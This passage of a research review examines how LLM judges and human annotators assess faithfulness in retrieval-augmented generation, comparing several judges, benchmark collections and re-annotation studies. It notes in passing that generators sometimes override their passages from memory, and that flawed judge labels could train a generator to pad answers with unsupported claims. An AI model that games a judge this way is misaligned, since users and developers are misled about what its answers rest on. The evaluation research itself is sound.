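The main comparison uses the 912 items that exist in all three versions. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the judge, the mean faithfulness scores were 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 lower than factual ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Telling the generators to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference. In some clear cases, though, a model overrode its input. For example, when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620.

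The penalty was 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs. Someone who used only DeepSeek as the judge would have concluded that disbelief affects generators much more.

To decide which judge to trust, the researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves, without seeing the generators' names or the scores from an initial DeepSeek run. They revised the judge prompt repeatedly to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to these labels. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 outputs as a fresh test and ran all the judges on both samples. The kappas below use quadratic weights.

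| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 new items | Same score as people, tuning | Same score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

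DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 on the 540 items used to tune the prompt to 0.350 on the second sample, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. Kochelka and colleagues had tuned the prompt for DeepSeek, and they take the fall as a sign that it had overfitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on those 540 items. The second sample had 108 items, too few to measure the fall precisely, but the tuning sample alone would not have revealed it. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both samples, but scoring all 102,492 outputs with it would have cost too much, so the researchers chose Kimi.

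Kimi has a bias of its own. On the 648 labelled outputs, it scored factual inputs 0.35 points higher than people did, but counterfactual inputs only 0.16 higher. The difference, 0.19, is nearly four times the penalty it found for the generators, so the judge's bias could explain the whole penalty. (One can't simply subtract it, because the labelled sample contains more poor outputs than the full set.)

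It isn't clear that disbelief causes this bias. When Kimi was asked to classify the sentences it was scoring, it labeled 44% of the factual ones counterfactual, and it scored the sentences it labeled counterfactual no more harshly than people did. Telling the judge which inputs were altered doesn't solve the problem. It raised DeepSeek's scores by 0.148 but lowered their agreement with people's scores, and it barely changed Kimi's.

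These biases are far smaller than those Lee and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Newer judges probably explain part of the difference, and so does the choice of facts. Few models have strong priors about local Czech history, so a test like this may understate a judge's bias when a passage contradicts a well-known fact.

### What each mistake would teach a generator

If a judge accepts true claims that the passages lack, a generator trained on its labels can learn to pad answers with claims from memory. For example, a four-sentence answer with one sentence marked unsupported scores 0.75, and adding two well-known facts from memory raises the score to 0.83. Most of the added claims will be true on famous topics, but on obscure ones the generator's memory is less reliable and the judge is less able to catch its mistakes.

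A judge that rejects false claims stated in the passages would teach the generator to trust its memory over the passages, which defeats the purpose of RAG. For example, one answer might follow the faulty passage 2 and give 1900 as a leap year, while another contradicts the passage from memory. A faithfulness judge prefers the first answer, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge prefers the second, which reverses the DPO pair, even though the answer it rewards in this case is true. Such reversals may be less common for fast-changing facts, since judges have been found to defer more to the reference on those.

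Still, someone who asks about 1900 wants the truth, and a reward based only on faithfulness gives the top score to an answer that repeats a wrong or outdated passage. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, argue that such rewards make models rely too heavily on their sources. They instead train a reward model on labels for both faithfulness and correctness. Annotators first marked whether each of 93,322 sentences from answers to Chinese search queries was faithful to the supporting documents. A different annotator then used web searches and reference works to check whether the sentence was true, and wrote a brief reason. The two labels place each sentence in one of the four rows of the table at the start of this section. The reward model follows the same order, first assessing faithfulness, then giving its reasoning, and then assessing correctness.

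The gains were small. On new queries, the best version had an F1 of 0.345 for finding false sentences, compared with 0.319 for a model trained only on sentence-level correctness labels. Flagging every sentence would have scored about 0.22. The best version identified the worst answer to a question 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the model trained only on sentence labels. Picking at random would be right about 25% of the time, since each question had about four answers.

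Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, using this reward alone and together with a second reward for usefulness. They used GPT-4.1 to count the answers in which every sentence was correct.

| Reward | 94 difficult search queries | 100 questions from CRUD, a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

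Ma and colleagues did not train a generator on faithfulness alone, so their results don't show that a correctness reward works better than a faithfulness reward. Their opening example, which they present as too much reliance on a source, is also weaker than it looks. A document gives 1949 as the publication year of the novel *1984*, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, which was 1948. The document gives no date of writing, so a careful faithfulness judge would already reject the claim.

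There is a strong reason to check correctness as well when sources may be wrong, but support and truth should have separate labels because a combined score hides which kind of problem occurred. A claim that is supported but false points to a problem with the passages, so the developer should fix the search step or the documents. If a claim is true but unsupported, the generator is answering from memory.

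## Which human-annotated collections exist, and how were they made?

Checking a judge requires text that people have already labelled for support, and little of it exists for RAG. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a token-by-token detector, describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG collection that its authors know of in which people marked unsupported text finely enough to test such a detector.

### How RAGTruth was made

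Niu and colleagues started from 2,965 inputs. These were 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp, and 943 news articles. Each question came with three retrieved passages, and each venue with a structured record (parking, reservations, wifi and so on) and up to three customer reviews. Six models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each answered the questions, described the venues and summarised the articles. The researchers did not ask the models to make mistakes, and for the questions they told them to rely strictly on the passages and to decline if the passages weren't enough.

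Only the question-answering task uses retrieved passages, so about a third of the collection is RAG in the strict sense. In the other two tasks, the model must still stick to a supplied text.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked the exact words that the source did not support, and labeled each marked span as one of four types.

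| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 3D ultrasound pictures are best at 24 to 30 weeks | They are best at 20 to 32 weeks |
| Subtle conflict | The place is crowded all the time | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

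Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, without correction for chance. If each annotator marked something in about 43% of responses, the share in the final labels, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.83. Spans can't be estimated the same way because Niu and colleagues do not say what counted as agreement on a span.

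The collection has 14,289 marked spans, and two extra tags let users apply a looser standard. One tag covers statements that may be true but are not in the source, such as the name of a local police officer. It applies to 13.5% of all spans and to 29% of those in answers to questions. A judge that checked whether statements were true, rather than whether the source supported them, could therefore miss more than a quarter of the marked errors in the RAG part.

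The other tag concerns empty fields in the Yelp records. If a record has no value for outdoor seating, for example, some models write that there is none, and the annotators counted this as baseless. This convention most affects GPT-4, the best generator, accounting for 209 of the 354 spans marked in its business descriptions.

### An uneven spread of errors

Annotators marked something in 68.6% of the business descriptions, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that superficial features of the data may therefore correlate with the label. Based on the published counts, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.61 over the whole collection, without comparing a single response with its source. Results reported separately for each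 task are much harder to inflate this way.

The generators differ as well. GPT-4 has only 48 flawed answers among its 989 question-answering responses. Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs as a test set, 150 from each task, which would include about seven of those 48 if the flawed answers are spread evenly. A developer whose generator makes mistakes like GPT-4's can learn very little from seven answers. The 2,700 test responses are also not fully independent, because each input appears six times.

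### Detection results, then and since

In 2024, Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to list the unsupported spans in each test response. It caught 97.9% of the flawed responses, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged were flawed. It flagged about twice as many responses as the annotators did. Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on the other 15,090 responses, had a much higher F1 for both responses and spans.

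Part of that advantage probably comes from learning the annotators' conventions. GPT-4-turbo was instructed not to flag information inferred from the source, but the annotators' definition of subtle baseless information includes inferred details. A fine-tuned model can learn what the annotators marked from thousands of examples, while a prompted model relies on its instructions. But the fine-tuned Llama found only 2.5% of the text marked as subtle conflict, while GPT-4-turbo found 63.4%.

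In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report newer results on the same test set. They trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on RAGTruth's training responses. During training, they used a larger model to generate leading questions and comments on the detector's mistakes, instructing that model not to reveal the answer.

| Detector | Response F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted (2024) | 63.4 | 28.3 |
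| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned (2024) | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, larger model (2025) | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | not reported | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | not reported | 51.8 |
| Dong and colleagues' model, before reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| Dong and colleagues' model, final | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The reinforcement learning made the detector better at locating errors but hardly changed its ability to tell which responses contain them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports an F1 of 74.5 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and 74.3 for a 7-billion-parameter detector trained by self-play.

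GPT-5 found 71% of the text that annotators had marked, compared with 60% for Dong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5's F1 is still low because annotators had marked only 31% of the text it flagged. Some of the other 69% may be real errors, since Yu and colleagues re-annotated the test responses and added many spans missing from the original labels.

*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to newer generators by adding responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled these responses, so the labels can't replace human ones.

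### TofuEval, HaluEval and LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) built *TofuEval* by having language models of several sizes summarise interviews and meetings with a focus on a given topic. The summaries contain naturally occurring errors. People originally gave each sentence a binary label, either consistent or inconsistent with the dialogue.

Dialogue is difficult because speakers correct and qualify one another. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary reports that airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control "but experts disagree", although the expert in the interview disputes only the part about labour. In 2024, specialised checkers could outperform GPT-4 at judging TofuEval's summaries. By 2025, GPT-4o was ahead, at least on the meeting summaries. Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 81.6% for GPT-4o with its best prompt and 78.8%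 for the best small checker.

Most of the errors in *HaluEval* (2023) were planted. ChatGPT wrote false versions of correct answers, dialogue replies and summaries, and a filtering step then selected among them. Each label records whether an item contains the correct or the false version, so the labels need no conversion, but nobody had to read the items to assign them. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) describes the collection as 30,000 of these planted items plus 5,000 human-annotated ChatGPT responses to general queries. The responses to general queries had no supplied passages, so their labels largely concern truth rather than faithfulness to a source. HaluEval is therefore much less useful for checking RAG judges than its size suggests.

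*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact by combining ten existing collections, including TofuEval, into pairs of a document and a claim. People had labelled every pair, and nobody had inserted errors into the claims. Most claims are sentences written by language models, but one collection uses human-written claims from Wikipedia. To make the labels uniform, *MiniCheck* called a claim unsupported whether the document contradicts it or merely fails to establish it. Contradictions were rare, so this lost little information, but the merged labels can't show whether a judge detects one kind of unsupported claim better than the other.

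The ten collections also differ in whether the generator had the document while writing. In some, it answered from memory and someone looked for evidence afterwards, so a mismatch is little evidence of how the generator uses passages. A judge could have a good average score over all ten even if it did poorly on the few that resemble RAG.

The comparison below also includes two collections relevant to choosing items. FaithBench contains article summaries on which automatic judges often disagreed, and Thakur and colleagues used the TREC labels to compare GPT-4o with annotators.

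| Collection | Year | Size and labelled unit | Who wrote the text | Who labelled it | How items were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 2024 | 17,790 responses, by span | Six models from 2023 | Two paid annotators, sometimes a third review | Mostly random inputs, natural errors |
| TofuEval | 2024 | Dialogue summaries, by sentence | Models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna | Human annotators | Chosen topics, natural errors |
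| HaluEval | 2023 | 35,000 items, as a whole | ChatGPT, plus correct texts from older datasets | People for 5,000, the construction method for 30,000 | Mostly planted errors |
| LLM-AggreFact | 2024 | About 13,000 test claims | Many models, some people | The annotators of ten earlier collections | Pooled from those collections |
| FaithBench | 2025 | 750 summaries, by span | Ten models, including GPT-4o | Human annotators | Articles on which judges disagreed |
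| TREC support labels | 2024 | 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage | Systems submitted to the track | NIST annotators | Answers to the track's questions |

### How the choice of items changes a score

A judge's score on naturally produced errors estimates how well it would do on similar text from similar generators. But natural sampling gives few examples of rare errors. GPT-4, for example, produced only 48 flawed answers.

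Planting errors ensures that a collection has enough of them. It is also the best way to test for one particular weakness, as Qi and colleagues did when they added true and false descriptions to names. But the score then depends on which errors the person or model planting them thought of. Niu and colleagues argue that artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones. A judge might also learn to recognise the planting model's style instead of checking the claim. Some attempts to plant errors also fail, and *HaluEval* acknowledges that the quality of its false versions depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. Because the designer decides how many errors to plant, precision and raw agreement on such a set don't predict what they will be in use.

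Selecting hard cases lowers scores by design. Suppose two judges each assess about 90% of summaries correctly and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on about 18% of the summaries, and exactly one of them is right each time. A test made only of these disagreements would give both judges 50%, the same as random guessing.

FaithBench is less extreme, because its designers selected whole articles and kept all ten summaries of each, but the effect is still large. With the same prompt, Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 83.2% for o3-mini on RAGTruth's summaries and 63.3% on FaithBench's, although o3-mini wasn't used in the selection. Judges that were used are at a further disadvantage, because the articles were chosen partly because those judges disagreed. So a low score on FaithBench doesn't show that a judge fails on ordinary summaries. It is more useful for testing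 whether a new judge can handle cases that were difficult for older ones.

### Why a fine-tuned judge needs a second collection

A judge fine-tuned on a collection learns to assess support, but it also learns how often errors occur in that collection, which generators make them and where the annotators tend to draw span boundaries. Test responses from the same collection share these patterns, so a high score on them could come from general skill or from familiarity with the collection.

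*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) puts human-annotated span labels from six datasets into one format and runs the same detectors on all of them. It averages F1 over individual responses, so its scores are not comparable with the RAGTruth figures above.

| Test set | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.603 |
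| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.387 |
| Zhou, summaries by older models | 0.357 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| Mu-SHROOM, questions without passages | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |
| FAVABench, questions without passages | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

The fine-tuned Llama easily beats GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth but loses to it on three of the other four sets. Huang and Lane attribute this partly to differences in error rates. Annotators marked little text in RAGTruth's training summaries, and the fine-tuned model still marks little text on a set with many more errors. The PsiloQA detector, trained on examples 96% of which contained errors, marks too much text when errors are rarer, and scores 0.072 on RAGTruth's answers to questions.

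The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 overstates how badly the detectors generalise. Scores are averaged over responses, and a response with no errors gets full marks if the detector flags nothing. About 70% of RAGTruth's answers and summaries have no errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would score around 0.7 on each of the first two rows, well above GPT-5-mini. In the Zhou summaries, 91% of responses contain errors, and the same detector would score about 0.09. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether a detector's tendency to flag errors suits the test set. A mismatch is still a problem for anyone who plans to use a RAGTruth-trained judge on text with a different error rate, but adjusting the judge's threshold may partly fix it.

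The last two rows are weaker evidence about RAG because the original responses had no passages, and Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve some afterwards. The labels concern factual errors, so they may not match what the added passages support.

Some improvements on RAGTruth carry over to other datasets. Dong and colleagues tested their RAGTruth-trained detector on LLM-AggreFact, where its mean balanced accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. On HaluEval, its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 67.5% for the GRPO version. The advantage over GRPO therefore did not come only from fitting RAGTruth's labels more closely.

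A second collection is a weaker test if it shares material with the first. TofuEval is part of LLM-AggreFact, so testing a judge on both counts some of the same examples twice. RAGTruth takes 628 of its news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which, according to *aiXamine* (2025), is also the source of HaluEval's summaries. Training a judge on one and testing it on the other therefore checks it on new errors, but in similar kinds of article. For a developer whose system answers questions about insurance contracts or medical records, a few hundred labelled answers from that system would be a better second test than another set of news summaries.

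## How reliable are the human labels themselves?

All the scores so far treat the human labels as correct. If annotators overlook an unsupported claim, a judge that finds it is marked wrong.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a whole text unfaithful, but annotators who give one verdict on a long text may be more forgiving. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary if most of it is right, and tested this on four benchmarks with one label per text.

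The researchers had no sentence-level human labels for these texts, so they had five open-weight models judge each sentence as supported (1) or not (0). They then combined the sentence labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies a strict rule: it is 1 only if every sentence is supported. The mean is the share of supported sentences. A summary with one unsupported sentence out of three has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

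This only works if the judge is accurate enough. One false alarm in a fully supported three-sentence summary changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean by only a third, so judge errors can make strict annotators look lenient. The next table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case where every text has three sentences, 80% of sentences are supported, and the annotators apply the strict rule perfectly.

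| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation of human labels with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Here the test is valid only for judges with an error rate below about 15%. Zhang and colleagues calculated this threshold for each benchmark. It was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which contains the other texts in LLM-AggreFact with at least two sentences. It was 50% for DiverSumm, a set of longer summaries, and for HaluEval's summaries. To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 texts from each benchmark. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, and each was below the threshold for its benchmark.

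The table below gives the results, with correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns come from a manual review of texts labeled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged something. An annotator checked the sentences that all five had flagged in up to 25 such texts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Texts | Judges for which the mean fits better | Qwen3-32B: minimum | Qwen3-32B: mean | "Faithful" texts with a flag from every judge | Checked sentences that were unsupported |
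|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval summaries | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One confirmed error is the claim in a RAGTruth answer that a Skype username can be used to find someone's IP address. The passages explain only how to find the username. Other confirmed errors matter less, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which is web navigation text that ended up in a summary.

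The manual review is small, but it shows that some texts labelled faithful contain unsupported sentences. The evidence that annotators average is weaker, especially on the two benchmarks where the results for all five judges favoured the mean. HaluEval's summary labels come from its construction rather than from annotators, so its result isn't evidence of how people label.

On AggreFact-Other, the annotator marked 54% of the sampled sentences as unclear or as fragments, which left only 28 for estimating the judges' error rates. If judges flag fragments, the minimum falls to 0 even for texts without errors. The maximum, which accepts a text if any one sentence is supported, fits these labels better than the minimum for all five judges. Annotators are unlikely to follow that rule, so poor sentence splitting probably explains part of the result.

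The paper states that the judges' error rates are below the threshold even at the top of their confidence intervals, but its appendix gives upper limits of 22% to 26% for AggreFact-CNN, where the threshold is 17.5%. The thresholds also assume that judges err equally often in both directions, but the judges had instructions to reject a sentence when in doubt.

A small difference between the two correlations doesn't show that the labels are sound, either. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes accept a text if at least half of its sentences are supported. On texts like those in AggreFact-CNN, the mean's advantage was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed this lenient rule.

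Finally, the test can't distinguish annotators who average from those who miss errors. Suppose the annotators in the three-sentence example apply the strict rule but miss half of the unsupported sentences. Even with a perfect judge, their labels would correlate at 0.62 with the minimum and 0.63 with the mean. Clearer instructions would help annotators who average, but not those who miss errors.

### How lenient labels favour a lenient judge

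Lenient labels can make a worse judge score higher than a better one. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain an unsupported claim, and annotators accept 20 of those 40. Two judges each wrongly reject three of the 60 clean answers and correctly reject 18 of the 20 flawed answers that the annotators rejected. Of the 20 flawed answers that the annotators accepted, the strict judge rejects 18 and the lenient judge rejects only two.

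| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the annotators | 77% | 93% |
| Agreement with correct labels | 93% | 77% |
| False acceptance rate, using the annotators' labels | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate, using correct labels | 10% | 50% |

A developer who trusted the annotators would choose the lenient judge and believe it misses one flawed answer in ten, when it actually misses half.

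### What re-annotation finds

RAGTruth's original annotators seem to have missed a lot of unsupported text. RAGTruth++, a re-annotation of 408 of its test responses by two independent annotators, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. In a larger re-annotation, Yu and colleagues had a language model check 2,675 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 where the model disagreed with the original labels. They found unsupported text in 676 responses that previously had no marks. Under the new labels, 1.68 times as many responses are flawed. If no responses went from flawed to clean, the flawed share rose from about 37% to about 62%.

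LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, looks like the lenient judge in the example. On RAGTruth++, 92% of the responses it flagged were flawed, but it flagged only 23% of the flawed responses. Its training labels may not be the only reason it missed so many, because two prompted detectors that weren't trained on those labels missed even more.

Other annotators, in data from the same benchmark, have been too strict, which is the opposite of averaging bias. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 117 (6.7%) mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. Many corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. Among the AggreFact-CNN claims, the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62 and the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, with 12 judged ambiguous.

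The two teams also differ on RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues found seven ambiguous claims among the 100 RAGTruth claims in their sample, and no net increase in unsupported claims. Errors should be rarer per claim than per response, which would explain part of the difference, but the teams probably also applied different standards for what counts as supported.

These rates don't apply to whole benchmarks. Seo and colleagues warn against generalising theirs, because they had already filtered out nearly half of the original claims and balanced the labels. Still, other studies found similar error rates. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) estimated that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong, and Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels they sampled from four other factual-consistency datasets.

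Corrections of this size can change which judge looks best. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter checker fell from second to fifth of nine models when Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims. In Nahum and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine, while DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 may have learned the annotators' mistakes during fine-tuning.

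However, the method exaggerates these changes. In both studies, people reviewed only labels that language models had disputed. A correction could therefore turn a model's apparent error into a correct answer, but mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues also had reviewers read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them.

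### Mistakes and real disagreements

Some of the missed errors are plain mistakes. In one RAGTruth source, an illness affected 95 passengers and five crew, but the response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other cases are less clear. One source describes Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the response describes it as a common route there. Yu and colleagues count this as unsupported, though some readers would accept it as a paraphrase.

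About a quarter of the 3,540 added spans involve numbers or logic. More than half are generalisations that go beyond the source or inferences stated as facts, which careful readers are most likely to disagree about. So the tenfold increase in RAGTruth++ and the 676 new flawed responses probably reflect a stricter standard as well as more careful reading.

Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous claims by the main cause.

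| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect context | 38% | The claim gives a person's full name, the document only part of it |
| Wording with several readings | 30% | A key term has two meanings |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical precision | 10% | The document has 1000.3, the claim 1000 |
| Other | 3% | |

How to treat outside knowledge is the hardest question for a RAG rubric to settle. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary stating that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket, so for them the article supports the claim, but other readers can't tell whether it does.

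They propose a separate label for such sentences, "Out-Dependent". If $D$ is the document and $E$ is knowledge of the world, a sentence $s$ gets this label when

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup E \vDash s,$$

that is, when the document doesn't establish the sentence alone but does so together with outside knowledge. Sentences that have several readings with different labels are "Ambiguous". In 2,044 summary sentences, about 15% were unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous. For GPT-5's summaries, only 6% of sentences were unfaithful, but 16% fell into the two uncertain categories. Its error rate is therefore anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on how one counts them.

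The new Out-Dependent label is a weak fit for RAG because it covers two kinds of outside knowledge. Knowing about green jackets helps a reader interpret what the article already says. The clause about Julius Caesar in the leap-year answer adds a new fact, but it would also be Out-Dependent because it is true. A rubric could allow the first kind of knowledge and reject the second.

### How to get better labels

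Labelling every sentence forces annotators to look at each one, and lets the evaluator, rather than the annotators, apply the strict rule afterwards. Asking for finer marks alone isn't enough. RAGTruth's annotators marked exact words, but they could miss an error by marking nothing, and they had six responses to read on each page.

Sentence labels can still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues split human-labelled sentences from TofuEval and MSumBench into about five small claims each. For every judge, the average of the claim scores again matched the human labels better than the lowest score did. They then checked 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all five judges had flagged a claim. Nine contained a real error, such as "Resolution 20-0386" where the source had 21-0386. The judges were wrong about the other 11, so their flags can help choose what to recheck but can't replace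 the human labels.

Written justifications make careless labels easier to spot. Ding and colleagues required evidence and reasoning for every unfaithful sentence, and a link to a reliable source for every Out-Dependent one. Requiring evidence for the sentences that annotators accept would be a better way to catch missed errors. Annotators could, for example, select the passage that supports each sentence. An annotator who had to do this for the Skype sentence would probably have noticed that no passage mentioned IP addresses.

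Even trained annotators make enough mistakes that a second annotator is needed. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a RAG benchmark with long passages, individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If a perfect judge were scored against labels that are 77% accurate, it would appear to be wrong on almost a quarter of the items.

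Discussion, or adjudication, resolves many of the remaining differences. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 disputed items when they labelled them independently, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 for the experts before discussion and 0.07 for untrained crowd workers.

Agreement after discussion can also hide real ambiguity, because one person may just give in. Yu and colleagues left under 0.5% of their reviewed cases unresolved, whereas Seo and colleagues let reviewers mark items as debatable and classified 46% of theirs as ambiguous. It therefore helps to keep the labels from before the discussion and give annotators an "unclear" option. FaithBench already has intermediate labels, though Ding and colleagues consider them too vague. Dropping the unclear items will make the judge look better than it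 is, so it is safer to calculate its scores twice, counting those items first as supported and then as unsupported.

Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes to label each claim. At that pace, and at the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, having two people label 500 claims would cost about $1,700, not counting time for discussion.

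## How closely do LLM judges match human annotators?

Human labels contain errors, so agreement with them measures how closely a judge matches particular people following particular instructions. One large comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where research teams run their systems on a shared task and NIST assesses the output.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

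For TREC's 2024 RAG track, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's support grades with those of NIST's assessors on 45 submitted systems and 36 questions from Bing's search logs. The systems split their answers into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages for each. To cover more questions, the assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first passage cited for a sentence and graded its support as full, partial or none.

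On 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch, and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of them. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of grades.

| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

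In 83% of the disagreements, one side had chosen partial support. GPT-4o was also the more lenient side in 70% of them.

The false acceptance rate depends heavily on how partly supported sentences are counted. When they count as unsupported, GPT-4o accepted 27% of the sentences that assessors rejected and rejected 25% of those they accepted. When they count as supported, the figures are 61% and 7%. Counting them as unsupported fits the usual rule for RAG, since part of each sentence has no support.

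LLM and human grades matched much more closely for whole systems than for individual answers. A system's score is the average of its grades, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In the conference version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), Kendall's $\tau$ between the LLM and human rankings of systems was 0.88. It was only 0.47 when each system's answer to each question counted separately, and a filter or a reward has to work at that level.

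### Editing the model's labels

On the other 14 questions, assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa, calculated from the published percentages, rose from about 0.33 to 0.57.

The higher agreement doesn't show that the labels got better. An assessor who accepts a suggested grade without checking it agrees with the model whether the grade is right or wrong. If assessors had done this for 36% of the pairs and labelled the rest as before, agreement would have risen from 56% to 72% without anyone judging the pairs more accurately.

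The pattern of changes looks more like assessors deferring to the suggestions than benefiting from them, though a suggestion can also help, for example by prompting an assessor to reread a passage they had skimmed. Agreement rose mainly because there were fewer disagreements between neighbouring grades, where a suggestion can most easily change the decision. The most extreme common disagreement, where GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none, rose from 5.9% to 6.3% of pairs. The system rankings also matched less well, with a $\tau$ of 0.79. None of this is conclusive, because the two groups of questions were different. A cleaner test would have assessors label the same pairs with and without suggestions, then compare both sets of labels with a careful third set.

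### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues had one independent assessor relabel 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch.

| How NIST's assessors worked | Independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with NIST's assessor | Agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Editing GPT-4o's grades | 52% | 37% | 11% |

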